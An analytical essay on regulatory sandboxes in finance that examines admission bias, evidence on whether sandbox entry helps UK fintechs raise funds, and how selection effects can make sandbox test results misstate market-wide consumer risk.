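In the 2019 cross-border testing pilot run by the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), 17 regulators received 44 applications and chose eight firms, none of which reached testing. GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020) noted "a noticeable lack of applications from large or international firms" and suggested that the one-month application window had been too short or the benefits unclear. Large firms may also have had less use for the program because they could already approach foreign regulators through their own local offices.

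In the first full round, 23 regulators received 38 applications and accepted nine firms, two of which reached live testing. GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) attributes most of the losses to readiness and differences between national rules. Some regulators accepted unauthorised firms, while others required a firm to be authorised or to have an authorised partner. Several applicants wrongly expected the regulators to find partners for them. GFIN says six accepted firms withdrew or failed to agree a testing plan with every regulator involved, but the totals imply seven.

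Such requirements favour firms with business contacts in several countries, even when no official knows anyone at the firm. Publicity may also have favoured connected firms. Some firms missed the round because they hadn't heard of it or didn't apply by the deadline, which was presumably less likely for a firm in regular contact with its regulator.

The two firms that tested were specialists in reporting and data, not large financial companies. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, had software that searched corporate disclosures for signs of misconduct or financial trouble. Business Reporting – Advisory Group, from Poland, tested a platform for collecting data on companies' sustainability risks. Both made tools that regulators could use in their own work. Such products made up the largest group of applications. They were easier to admit because many countries did not require their makers to hold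 a licence.

But officials also had an unusual interest in the results. During the Bedrock test, discussions with regulators led the company to turn its product into a supervisory tool, which Canadian regulators then continued developing with it. Bedrock also worked with Australia's securities regulator, which put it in a good position to apply for a government grant, and it won one. This resembles the compounding benefits that Knight and Mitchell predict, although the recipient was a newcomer. Officials may simply have valued a useful product. Still, a regulator that might use the product it is judging has a reason to favour it, regardless of the firm's size or connections.

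### South Korea's shift towards financial companies

South Korea provides the clearest official evidence that established firms can come to dominate a sandbox. Its Financial Services Commission opened the program in April 2019. Fintechs fell from 56% of designated firms in 2019 to 7% in 2025, according to Commission figures reported by Digital Today, a Korean technology news outlet. Financial companies accounted for 76% of all approvals up to the end of 2025.

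The fall in fintechs' share from 56% to 7% is too large to dismiss as an accident of small numbers. If the number of fintechs had stayed constant, the total number of designated firms would have had to grow eightfold. The Commission said that participation by fintech start-ups had declined and that the program had become concentrated around financial companies. To address this, it proposed lowering entry barriers for start-ups and giving them more help to move into regulated finance afterwards.

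This is strong evidence that a sandbox does not automatically serve outsiders, but weaker evidence that officials favoured incumbents, because the published shares cover only designated firms, not all applicants. Start-ups may have stopped applying, perhaps because they saw no way to continue after the test. Financial companies may have applied more often for relief from rules that bind only them. Some of the fintechs of 2019 could also have become licensed financial companies by 2025 and so changed category.

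The Financial Services Commission designed the program for established firms as well as newcomers. In an early notice, issued when it had designated 110 services, it described the program as an opportunity for "financial institutions, fintechs and start-ups". Banks therefore broke no rules by taking part, though a share of three-quarters was evidently more than the Commission wanted.

Approval rates by type of firm would help separate these explanations. The Datasphere Initiative's *Korea’s Financial Sandbox* reports that the program has received 2,211 applications, but that total is for banks and start-ups together.

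### What a test for connections would need

Even complete approval rates would not show whether connections help, because a start-up can be better connected than a bank. To test this, a researcher would first need data on individual applicants, including rejected ones, and ideally on eligible firms that never applied. Well-connected firms may hear informally that an application would fail and not submit it, which would raise their success rate even if officials treated every application alike.

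The researcher would also need a measure of ties. The simplest is whether a firm had former officials among its staff, directors or advisers. Other possible measures are lobbying, shared past employers and seats on the regulator's advisory panels. The ties must predate the application, since a successful applicant might later hire a former official to help with its authorisation and would then appear to have had ties when it applied.

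The hardest part is to control for quality. Imagine a sandbox with 200 applicants, 40 of them connected. Officials admit 13 of the connected firms (32.5%) and 28 of the other 160 (17.5%), which looks like clear favouritism. Now divide the applications by quality:

| | Connected firms admitted | Other firms admitted | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applications | 12 of 30 | 16 of 40 | 40% |
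| Weak applications | 1 of 10 | 12 of 120 | 10% |

Connected and unconnected firms do equally well when their applications are similarly strong. Connected firms do better overall only because three-quarters of them sent strong applications, compared with a quarter of unconnected firms.

Whether this clears the officials depends on what made the applications strong. A former regulator knows what a panel wants to read, and can make an average product look ready. Controlling for the quality of the application removes that advantage, so the comparison measures only the officials' preference between equally good applications. A rejected start-up might reasonably consider both the advantage and the preference unfair. The researcher could distinguish good products from well-written applications by asking independent experts to score the products without knowing who made them.

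Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, ran a test of this kind on US bank bailouts. Under the Troubled Asset Relief Program, created during the 2008 financial crisis, the US government invested public money in banks that applied for it. Duchin and Sosyura collected data on the applications by hand, so they could study how officials chose among all applicants, not just which banks received money. They measured several kinds of connection, including a bank's location in a particular politician's district, lobbying, campaign contributions and the employment of connected directors. Connected banks were more likely to receive funds, even after controls for other characteristics.

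Duchin and Sosyura also found that investments in connected banks performed worse than investments in unconnected ones. This makes it less likely that officials chose connected banks mainly because they knew more about them and correctly judged them to be better investments. The evidence is still a correlation, and connected banks may have differed in ways the controls missed, but the two findings together are much harder to explain without favouritism than either one alone.

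A sandbox would be harder to study. Listed banks publish detailed accounts and have a share price, so researchers can compare their condition before the decision and their performance after it. Many sandbox applicants are young private companies that have neither. Researchers could use survival, later authorisation or customer complaints to measure performance instead, but officials directly influence authorisation. A connected firm might also receive more help during the test, and its later success would then make it harder to detect that it had been admitted under a lower standard.

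Small intakes also make favouritism hard to detect. Suppose that ten of Brazil's 52 projects had come from connected firms. If connections made no difference, one or two of the ten would typically have been among the seven admitted. Three or more would get in by chance about 12% of the time, so a success rate of 30% for connected firms, against 10% for the rest, would be weak evidence of favouritism. Four or more would get in by chance only about 2% of the time. South Korea's 2,211 applications could reveal a much smaller preference, if the Commission let researchers see the rejected ones and the names of the people behind them.

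## Whether admission makes firms succeed or picks those that would

Unfair admission matters more if a place in the sandbox is worth having. Knight and Mitchell assume that it is, and so do the firms that apply. But firms that get in may do well because the sandbox helped them, or because they were already stronger than other firms. Two teams of economists studied the UK sandbox to try to separate these explanations and reached different conclusions.

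### The FCA's early success figures

In its 2017 report on the sandbox's first year, the FCA listed several "indicators of success". Three-quarters of the firms accepted into cohort 1 completed testing. Of the firms that completed it, around 90% were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. Of all 24 accepted firms, about two-thirds were moving towards a wider launch and at least 30% had received investment.

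Without a comparison group, these figures don't show that the sandbox had any effect. The FCA admits only firms that look ready to test, and most of those would probably move towards launch anyway. Perhaps 40% of similar start-ups outside the sandbox also found investors that year, but the FCA gave no figure for them. The FCA also reported that around a third of the firms that tested in cohort 1 used what they had learned to change their business model significantly before launch. This figure is more informative because it links a change to the test, though it still relies on the firms' own accounts.

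Later figures include comparison groups, but these are poorly matched. eMarketer's *More than one fifth of fintechs in the UK regulators sandbox* reported that, in a 2021 count, 22% of sandbox firms had gone out of business, compared with 60% of new UK firms in general. Most new firms are not fintechs, and few have had to convince a panel of officials that their plan is workable.

The ScaleUp Institute, which supports fast-growing UK companies, used a better comparison group. According to its *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*, about 80% of successful applicants from the first five cohorts were still operating, compared with 57% of unsuccessful ones. But officials will have rejected some applicants for lacking money, staff or partners, and firms like that fail more often anyway. The 23-point gap therefore reflects both any help the sandbox gave firms and the differences that got them admitted.

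### Separating selection from effect

The invented figures in the table show how a researcher might separate the two explanations. They give the share of firms that raise money in a year, for firms admitted to a sandbox and for matched controls. The controls are firms outside the program, chosen because they resemble participants in recorded traits such as age and industry.

| | Year before entry | Year after entry | Change |
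|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted firms | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Matched controls | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

After entry, admitted firms are 15 percentage points more likely than controls to raise money. But 10 of those points were there before anyone entered, so they reflect selection. Comparing admitted firms only with their own past also overstates the effect, at 10 points, because the controls rose by 5 points over the same period. Subtracting that general rise leaves 5 points as the effect of the sandbox.

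Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the admitted firms would have followed the same trend as the controls if they had stayed outside the sandbox. This assumption could easily be wrong. If firms tend to apply just before they start looking for investors, their rate might have risen to 40% anyway. The sandbox would then have had no effect, although every number in the table would be the same.

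### Comparing earlier with later participants

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, applied this method to the FCA's first five cohorts. They used records of investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 in PitchBook, a commercial database. The FCA had accepted 118 firms by then, and they found 106 of them in PitchBook. They excluded eight firms that were, or belonged to, large or listed companies, as well as firms with incomplete records. Their main sample had 56 firms and 908 firm-quarters (one firm observed for three months). Start-ups that never attracted an investor are less likely to appear in a database of deals, so the sample may over-represent firms that already interested investors.

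Their first comparison uses only participants. A firm that entered in November 2016 could benefit from then on, while a firm that entered in April 2019 had to wait, so the later firm can serve as a control for the earlier one in between. Both firms eventually passed the FCA's selection, which removes much of the difference between insiders and outsiders. In words, the regression is:

*Money a firm raises in a quarter = the firm's own usual level + the general level in that quarter + β if the firm has entered the sandbox + chance variation*

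The firm's usual level accounts for anything stable about it, such as a talented founder. The general level accounts for booms and slumps that affect every firm. β is the change after entry that remains once both are accounted for. Cornelli and colleagues also let this change vary with the firm's age, its location and the gender of its chief executive.

They estimated β at 0.148, which they read as about 15% more capital. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points. Since the average chance across the sample was 6.1%, they describe this as an increase of about 50%.

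One concern is that later cohorts differed from earlier ones. Cornelli and colleagues checked and found few significant differences, although firms in cohort 5 were much less likely to be in London than those in cohort 1. With only 56 firms across five cohorts, the check could detect only large differences.

Their second comparison uses firms that never entered the sandbox. From a random sample of about 1,400 fintechs, they selected controls that fell into the same broad categories as sandbox firms for age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender. This gave them 54 sandbox firms and 158 controls. The results were almost the same: sandbox firms raised 15.1% more capital, and their chance of raising money rose by 3.3 percentage points.

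The final version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), has the same headline estimates of 15% and 50%. It also reports that entry had significant positive effects on survival and patenting. The FCA's ten-year review cites both funding figures as the findings of "an independent study". The Global City's promotional article *When regulation enables innovation* goes further and calls the sandbox's effect "immediate and measurable".

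### How much weight the 15% can bear

The 15% is hard to interpret because firms raised nothing in 94% of firm-quarters, and a percentage increase from zero has no meaning. In the 2020 version, Cornelli and colleagues dealt with this by adding 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. This is a common fix, but the result depends on the unit of money, since the added 1 could be one dollar or a hundred million dollars.

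Cornelli and colleagues' summary statistics imply that they measured money in hundreds of millions of dollars. On that scale, going from raising nothing to raising $1 million counts as an increase of about 1%. If they had measured in millions, the same change would have counted as about 69%. The 15% figure is therefore not a forecast of how much more an admitted firm will raise. The estimate for whether a firm raised any money doesn't depend on the unit. They also found positive effects using statistical models designed for data with many zeros.

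The size of the estimate also depends on how the researchers chose the controls. Two other standard matching methods gave estimates between 3% and 6%, rather than 15%. All the estimates were statistically significant, so they support the claim that participants raised more after entry, but the FCA's "15% more" is at the top of the range.

### Admission as a seal of approval

Cornelli and colleagues considered three ways the sandbox might help firms raise money. It could bring publicity, reassure investors about a firm's quality, or reduce legal uncertainty through the case officer's guidance. They argue for the last two.

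Their best evidence is the timing of the gain, which was concentrated in the first two quarters after entry. When they left out the first year, the estimate fell to about 4% and was no longer significant. Many firms would barely have started testing by the end of those two quarters. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox*, based on interviews with participants, notes that obtaining authorisation alone could take a few months after acceptance. With few test results available, investors were probably responding to the news of admission, which points to a certification effect.

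The pattern across firms and investors fits this explanation. Firms older than the median gained only about a third as much as younger ones, which have less of a track record for investors to judge. Distant investors with no history with a firm benefit most from someone else's judgment of it. The number of first-time investors per deal rose, and the share of investors from the United States rose by about 20 percentage points.

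Firms whose chief executive had a legal background gained less than half as much as other firms. Cornelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the case officer's guidance is valuable, since a lawyer needs less of it. The result is weak because it is significant only at the 10% level. A gap this large would appear up to one time in ten if legal background made no difference. Another possible explanation is that investors already trust a lawyer to handle regulation, so the FCA's approval adds less.

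A sharp rise in fundraising at entry could also come from firms timing their applications. A start-up preparing to launch needs both a test and money, and may seek them in the same few months. A couple of the managers Fahy interviewed had applied because banks or investors pressed them to, which suggests some funding talks began before admission. Cornelli and colleagues found no difference in fundraising trends before entry, but a firm preparing for its first funding round would not show one. They also note that some firms knew of their acceptance months before the official date, so a few of the "before" quarters may already include the effect of the news.

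If the certification effect is real, officials give admitted firms a commercial advantage whether or not they mean to. According to Deloitte, the FCA has insisted that it does not "pick winners", yet firms described acceptance as a "badge of honour". The UK government now promotes this benefit, telling firms in *Regulatory sandboxes what businesses can expect* that taking part could help them "build credibility with investors, customers and partners".

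Whether this advantage benefits anyone else depends on how well officials choose. If they can recognise promising firms, investors get information that would have cost them a lot to find out. If they can't, or if they favour firms they know, certification draws money to the wrong firms. The positive effect on survival may mean that officials chose well, but firms with more money also tend to last longer, so certification could keep a mediocre firm alive.

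The advantage may also come at a rival's expense. If an investor puts £1 million into an admitted start-up that would otherwise have gone to one the FCA rejected, the admitted firm is £1 million better off and the rejected one £1 million worse off. Comparing the two then shows a £2 million gap, even though total investment hasn't changed. Cornelli and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because sandbox firms raise little compared with the £3.8 billion of venture capital invested in the UK in 2016. That is reasonable for the market as a whole, but less so for a niche with only a handful of investors.

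Several firms told Deloitte that the FCA should share more lessons from the sandbox with the rest of the industry. Deloitte thought that publishing anonymised versions of the guidance would reduce participants' competitive advantage. It probably would, but only the part that comes from legal advice, because rivals who read the guidance would still lack the status of having been admitted to the sandbox.

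### Participants were larger before they entered

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to measure selection and effect together. They also studied the first five cohorts but left out companies more than seven years old at entry. They paired each remaining participant with a randomly chosen company founded in the same industry and year. After dropping companies with missing data, they had 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 pairs for fundraising. Their regression, in words, is:

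*Outcome = β if the company ever enters the sandbox + γ if it has already entered + the industry's level + the period's level + adjustments for age and location + chance variation*

Here β measures how participants differed from their controls before entry, and γ measures any further change afterwards. In the invented example above, β would be 10 points and γ would be 5. Cornelli and colleagues' regression can't estimate β, because the term for each firm's usual level already absorbs that difference.

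Participants were larger than the control companies, with an average of 22 employees compared with 11. They had liabilities of £3.2 million compared with £0.9 million, although their assets were not significantly different. They also raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for controls. None of the estimates of γ was significant in these comparisons. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox mostly screens companies and does little to speed them up.

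The comparison was demanding because the controls came from Beauhurst, a database of high-growth companies that includes start-ups for reasons such as having received an equity investment. Only 45 of the 111 sandbox companies were in it. Participants were larger and raised money more often than even these companies, which had already been identified as promising.

The screening that Hellmann and colleagues describe includes self-selection, because most of the controls presumably never applied, and larger start-ups may be more likely to apply. Their finding therefore does not show that FCA officials are good at picking companies.

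The evidence of selection is also weaker for fundraising than for size. When the regression includes only the term for ever entering, participants are significantly more likely to raise money in a quarter, by 4.6 points. Adding the term for having already entered gives an estimated gap before entry of 5.5 points, but this estimate is less precise and not significant.

### Why the two studies disagree

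Hellmann and colleagues found no significant change after entry, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. With matched controls, they estimated that the chance of raising money in a quarter fell by 1.4 percentage points. Their results imply a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Cornelli and colleagues' estimate of 3.3 points is well inside that range.

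| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms and controls in the matched fundraising sample | 54 and 158 | 38 and 38 |
| Average chance of raising money in a quarter | 6.1% (participants only) | 15.1% (participants and controls) |
| Change after entry, with matched controls | +3.3 points | −1.4 points (not significant) |
| Change after entry, participants only | +3.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |

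The two teams' results are closest when they compare participants only with each other. Hellmann and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 points is not far from the other team's 3.1, but it is much less precise. In the same type of comparison, they also found some evidence that participants took on more staff after entry, though it was significant only at the 10% level. They describe these results as similar to their main ones, which slightly understates them.

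Several things could explain the remaining difference. Cornelli and colleagues compared each firm with its own past, while Hellmann and colleagues adjusted only for the firm's industry. The two teams also used different databases and different kinds of controls, and Hellmann and colleagues looked at no more than three years before and after entry.

Hellmann and colleagues point to how each team handled age and location. They adjusted for these traits, while Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with them. This changes the meaning of β, which becomes the effect for a firm that scores zero on every trait the effect varies with. Here, that would be a newly founded firm outside London whose chief executive is a woman. Researchers can avoid this by centring each trait on its average, but Cornelli and colleagues do not mention doing so in the 2020 version. If they did not, the 15%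 applies to an unusual firm, since four-fifths of the chief executives in their sample were men and half of the firms were in London.

Together, the studies make it likely that participants were already stronger than similar firms, and fairly plausible that admission briefly boosted their fundraising. Neither gives much reason to think the boost lasted.

### Gains for firms outside the sandbox

Hellmann and colleagues' most surprising result concerns firms that never took part. For each industry and quarter from 2015 to 2020, they counted the companies that entered the sandbox, then checked whether more high-growth start-ups appeared in the same industry over the following year and whether more of them raised money. They left sandbox companies out of these totals.

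Each additional sandbox company in an industry was associated with roughly 10% more new high-growth start-ups two quarters later and about 6% more after three quarters. About 4% more companies raised money after four quarters. There were no similar increases in the year before a company entered the sandbox, which makes it less likely that the FCA was admitting companies from industries that were already growing quickly.

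Such gains, usually called spillovers, could arise because other firms can copy a solution that the regulator has accepted. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of the UK's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, where the public buys shares in small companies online. The platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform later could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement. When this happens, rivals also get part of the benefit that Knight and Mitchell see as a privilege, although the early participant keeps its head start.

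The evidence for spillovers is suggestive at best. Hellmann and colleagues estimated 18 coefficients, for two outcomes at nine points in time, so one or two would probably look statistically significant by chance. The result for new start-ups after two quarters is strong enough to survive an adjustment for this, but the fundraising result is not. Six months is also a short time for founders to notice a sandbox test, learn what the FCA accepted and set up a company.

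The industry categories are broad too. The two most common among participants were "other information technology and computer service activities" and computer programming, and a rise in new programming companies may have little to do with financial regulation. The FCA's favoured themes could also explain the pattern, since a theme that excites investors may attract both sandbox applications and new start-ups.

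Hellmann and colleagues took their control companies from the same industries as the participants. If the spillovers are real, the controls may have gained from the sandbox too, and comparing the two groups would then understate the effect of admission. If investment was diverted from the controls to the participants, the comparison would overstate it. The matched comparisons can't show which bias is larger.

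### Comparisons that are still missing

Neither team compared participants with rejected applicants. A matched control may resemble a participant in age and industry but have no interest in testing a new product, or no need to. A rejected applicant at least wanted to test one at the same time, so using rejected applicants as controls would remove much of the bias from firms applying just before they raise money. The FCA turned down 244 of the 375 applications to the first five cohorts, but it doesn't publish the rejected firms' names.

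Even with the names, a simple comparison would have the same problem as the ScaleUp Institute's survival rates. Comparing firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed out would be better, since the two groups should be of similar quality. That would require a record of how close each decision was. A lottery among qualified applicants would make such a record unnecessary.

The studies also have no data on connections. A founder who used to work at the regulator may find it easier to get a place and to impress investors. Comparing a firm with its own past removes any advantage that stays constant, but such ties may matter most around a launch, when firms tend to enter the sandbox. The closest measure in either study is Cornelli and colleagues' variable for whether the chief executive has a legal background, which captures expertise rather than connections.

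Finally, neither study measures what happened to customers. Investors care about customers' welfare only as far as it affects profits, and a lender that raises more money after admission could use it to sell more unsuitable loans. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or financial stability. By 2024 they had added survival and patents as outcomes, but these also measure how the firms did.

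## Why tests on admitted firms can misstate risk

Sandbox tests produce some evidence about harm to customers, but it comes from a few firms, a limited number of customers and about six months of use. A regulator that bases a market-wide rule on this evidence assumes that the rest of the market is similar.

The published evidence can differ from the market because it depends on which firms apply, which get in, which complete the test, which customers take part, how firms behave when officials are watching, and what the regulator publishes.

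### From the market to the published result

The first selection happens when firms decide whether to apply, before officials make any decision. Allen argues that what regulators learn is "skewed from the start" because every participant asked to join. Regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that don't need one because they designed their products to comply with existing law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them.

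These two gaps probably bias the results in opposite directions. Compliant firms may well sell safer products than average, so leaving them out would make the market look riskier than it is. A firm that denies being regulated may have no complaints process and no capital set aside for refunds, so leaving it out would make the market look safer than it is. The net effect depends on how common each kind of firm is, which the sandbox can't measure. Allen accepts that knowledge from a skewed sample can still be valuable.

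Admission criteria could also bias estimates of risk in either direction. The FCA counts customer safeguards and earlier testing in an applicant's favour, which should bring in careful firms. But its novelty criterion favours products whose risks are the least well known.

Some accepted firms then never test, including nine of the first 50 in the UK. If a start-up drops out because it can't meet the conditions for authorisation, it may well have had weaker controls than the firms that stayed, which would make the remaining results look safer. By contrast, a bank's blanket refusal to open accounts for payment firms stops careful and careless firms alike, so it leaves the regulator with less evidence about payments but doesn't obviously bias what is left. The same may be true of trading venues, which the FCA found start-ups struggled to test because operators must hold substantial capital and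 have thoroughly stress-tested systems.

The customers who take part are also a selected group. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, firms find their own customers, and the FCA strictly limits how many. A test should have enough customers to produce "statistically relevant" data, but the standards set no minimum number. They also allow some tests to use only sophisticated customers who have agreed to limit their claims for compensation. These customers may be better than most at spotting a bad product.

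Small firms in the first two cohorts had trouble finding customers, and some used a larger partner's customers instead. A savings app that partners with an established bank can get enough users for a test this way, but those users already have an account with the bank. The results may not hold for people without such an account, whom savings apps often aim to reach. Crampes and Estache (2023) point out in *Efficiency vs. equity concerns in regulatory sandboxes* that a sandbox shows an innovation's impact only in the sample tested. They recommend that regulators model in advance which consumers and firms would gain or lose, so that the test can check for those differences.

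Firms also have good reason to behave well during a test, because a case officer is watching and many of them will soon need full authorisation from the same regulator. The FCA also adds safeguards that may not continue after the test. In one early test of automated advice, an experienced adviser sat with the customer and could correct the software's recommendation before the customer received it. Many firms that sent money through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. A count of customers who lost money would then be close to zero even if transfers often failed.

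Officials should not remove these protections just to get cleaner data, but a well-designed test can protect customers and still measure the software's own errors. In another advice test, customers received the software's report immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had checked it. The firm could therefore record how often the adviser disagreed with the software. A regulator would need that figure before letting the software work alone, but the FCA's 2017 report does not include it.

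The product may also change between the test and the launch, as it did for a third of cohort 1 firms, which significantly altered their business models. In other cases, the test conditions last longer than expected. Allen cites a study of Canadian sandboxes for crypto trading platforms, in which the law professor Doug Sarro found that regulators kept using sandbox tools to oversee the platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Where that happens, a closely supervised test may be a fair guide to later behaviour, at least for the firms that took part.

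Regulators filter the evidence one last time when they publish it. In its 2017 review, the FCA described tests only in summary and without naming the firms. For example, it reported that the digital-currency transfers to South Africa cost 5% to 50% less than the best alternative, but not how many transfers the firm made. Readers therefore can't tell whether a record without problems reflects a reliable service or only a few payments. Other regulators may not see the details either. Allen suggests that officials who want "their" firms to succeed may be reluctant to share what they learn with authorities running similar trials.

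### How small differences add up

A hypothetical market of 1,000 products, each from a different firm, shows how much these filters can matter. Two hundred are careful products that harm 1% of their customers, and 800 are ordinary products that harm 6%, so the average harm rate across products is 5%. The table follows both kinds through a sandbox.

| Stage | Careful products (1% harm) | Ordinary products (6% harm) | Average harm |
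|---|---|---|---|
| On the market | 200 | 800 | 5.0% |
| Firm applies | 40 | 40 | 3.5% |
| Officials admit it | 12 | 6 | 2.7% |
| Firm completes the test | 10 | 4 | 2.4% |

The officials measured every tested product perfectly, but the average risk they found was less than half the true average. Careful products were ten times as likely as ordinary ones to complete a test (5% compared with 0.5%). They were four times as likely to apply, twice as likely to be admitted if they applied, and 1.25 times as likely to finish once admitted, and these ratios multiply to ten.

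More than half of the error arose before officials saw an application. If they had filled the places at random, the admitted products would have averaged about 3.5%, which is still too low. Publication could add to the error. If the regulator wrote case studies of six careful products and one ordinary one, readers would see an average of 1.7%.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for errors of this kind. Meng is a statistician at Harvard who was studying very large but unrepresentative datasets, and his formula works equally well for small ones. For a sandbox, it becomes:

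*Average harm among tested firms − market average = ρ · σ · √((1 − p)/p)*

Here p is the share of firms tested, and σ is the standard deviation of harm across all firms, a measure of how much harm varies between them. ρ is the correlation between being tested and causing harm. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative if safer firms are more likely to be tested.

In the example, p is 14/1,000, or 0.014, so the square root is about 8.39. The standard deviation is 2 percentage points and ρ is about −0.153. Multiplying the three gives −2.57 points, the gap between 5% and 2.43%.

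The formula is exact however firms were admitted, because it is only another way to write the difference between two averages. That difference equals the covariance between being tested and causing harm, divided by p. The covariance is ρσ√(p(1 − p)), and dividing by p gives the formula.

The formula shows how a weak correlation can produce a large error. A ρ of −0.153 would be considered weak in most research, but the sandbox tested so few of the firms that the square root multiplies it by more than eight. Even a ρ of −0.05 would make the average 0.8 points too low. Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be only about as accurate as a random sample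 of 400.

In the invented sandbox, the 14 tested products gave an even worse estimate than one product picked at random typically would have. Their estimate was off by 2.57 points. A perfect measurement of one random product would have been 1 point too high four times in five and 4 points too low otherwise, for a typical (root mean square) error of 2 points.

A regulator can't use the formula to correct its results, because calculating ρ requires the market average it is trying to find. But it can calculate how strong the selection would have to be to change a decision. Suppose it would keep a rule if average harm across the market were above 4%, and average harm in the sandbox is 2.4%. With the same p and σ, a ρ of about −0.09 would produce that sandbox result even if the market average were 4%. Officials who know how firms came to apply could then judge whether selection that strong is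 plausible.

The formula counts every firm equally, so its result is not the average customer's risk if a few firms serve most of the market. It also applies only if the recorded values can be trusted, as Meng stresses. If human advisers caught half of the errors during the tests, the 14 products would show 1.2% harm instead of 2.4%. The formula accounts for the gap between 5% and 2.4%, but not the further fall to 1.2%.

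### When the sandbox makes the market look worse

Selection can also make a market look more dangerous than it is. Suppose the 800 ordinary products consist of 700 familiar ones, which harm 5% of customers, and 100 novel ones, which harm 13%. They still average 6%, and the whole market still averages 5%. This time officials favor novel products, and the sandbox tests two careful products, four familiar ones and eight novel ones. These 14 products harm 9% of customers on average, and ρ is about +0.15.

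A regulator that took 9% as the market rate might impose expensive checks on 900 products that don't need them. It could avoid this by reporting results separately for novel and familiar products, although with only eight novel products and four familiar ones, each estimate would be rough.

It is unclear which of the two hypothetical sandboxes is closer to the FCA's. Hellmann and colleagues found that participants were larger than similar companies before they entered the sandbox, but a larger company doesn't necessarily sell a safer product. A critic who assumes that sandbox results always understate the market's risk may therefore adjust them in the wrong direction.

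### What zero incidents can rule out

Many small tests will end without a serious incident, but this does not show that the product is safe. Surgeons face the same problem when interpreting a run of operations without complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for such cases. If no events occur among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

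The rule gives the highest risk at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. If each customer has a risk r of harm, the chance that none of n customers is harmed is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A test with 300 customers and no incidents therefore rules out, at this level of confidence, a risk above 1%. If the product later reached a million customers, a 1% risk would mean 10,000 people harmed. To rule out a risk above one in 10,000, the firm would need 30,000 customers without an incident, which a sandbox designed for small-scale testing is unlikely to allow.

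The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. Suppose one product has no incidents among 300 customers and another has ten among 3,000. The limit for the first is 1% and the observed rate for the second is 0.33%, but this doesn't show that the first is three times as dangerous. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing the two kinds of figure makes comparisons incoherent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a version of this problem in drug safety. Guidance tells drug companies to use the 3/n rule for some side effects that emerge only after a drug is on sale, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

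The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. The harm from bad pension advice may not show for decades, so six months without a complaint is very weak evidence that the advice was good.

The rule also treats each customer as a separate trial, which is a problem when customers share software. If 300 people use the same program and it has a fault that appears only when interest rates rise sharply, all 300 will be fine until rates rise, and then many may be harmed at once. To estimate how many firms' software has a serious hidden fault, n should be the number of programs tested. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for 14 programs, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 19%. Even if officials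 had drawn the 14 at random, tested each one perfectly and found no faulty program, almost one in five on the market could still be faulty.

### Measured bias in other kinds of trial

Sandbox results could mislead for these reasons, but that does not establish that they have. Measuring the bias would require data on outcomes in the rest of the market, which sandboxes rarely provide. The best evidence comes from other programs in which early participants volunteered and researchers could compare them with later ones.

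Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters that the US company Opower sent to households on behalf of electricity suppliers. Each letter compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. Opower ran 111 randomised trials at different sites, covering 8.6 million households. Random assignment made each trial a reliable measure of the letters' effect at that site, so Allcott could check whether results at early sites predicted results at later ones.

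Households at the first ten trial sites cut their electricity use by 1.7% on average, compared with 1.26% at the next 101. A forecast based on the early trials would have overestimated the later savings by about a third, even though those trials covered 508,000 households.

Allcott traced the difference to several kinds of selection. Suppliers in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more strongly. Many suppliers also started with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save. For-profit suppliers tended to join later and saw smaller effects, possibly because their customers trusted them less. None of this was improper, and starting with the most responsive households was often sensible.

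Adjusting for known differences didn't help. Allcott used details such as electric heating, house size and swimming pools to predict the average effect at later sites. One method's prediction was 0.41 percentage points too high and another's was 0.66 points too high, compared with a gap of a little over 0.4 before any adjustment. For individual sites, the predictions had no correlation with the actual results. Regulators may likewise fail to correct for a skewed sandbox by adjusting for firms' age, size and industry, because the differences that matter may be ones nobody recorded.

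The study supports the worry about sandboxes only by analogy, because it measured a benefit rather than a harm and no regulator chose the sites. Allcott also notes that selection can work the other way, for example if keen early partners already run similar programs and have less to gain. He could measure the bias because Opower repeated nearly the same treatment 111 times, whereas a sandbox usually tests a different product each time. Still, if ten randomised trials covering half a million households could give misleading results, a test with a few hundred customers of one firm probably can too.

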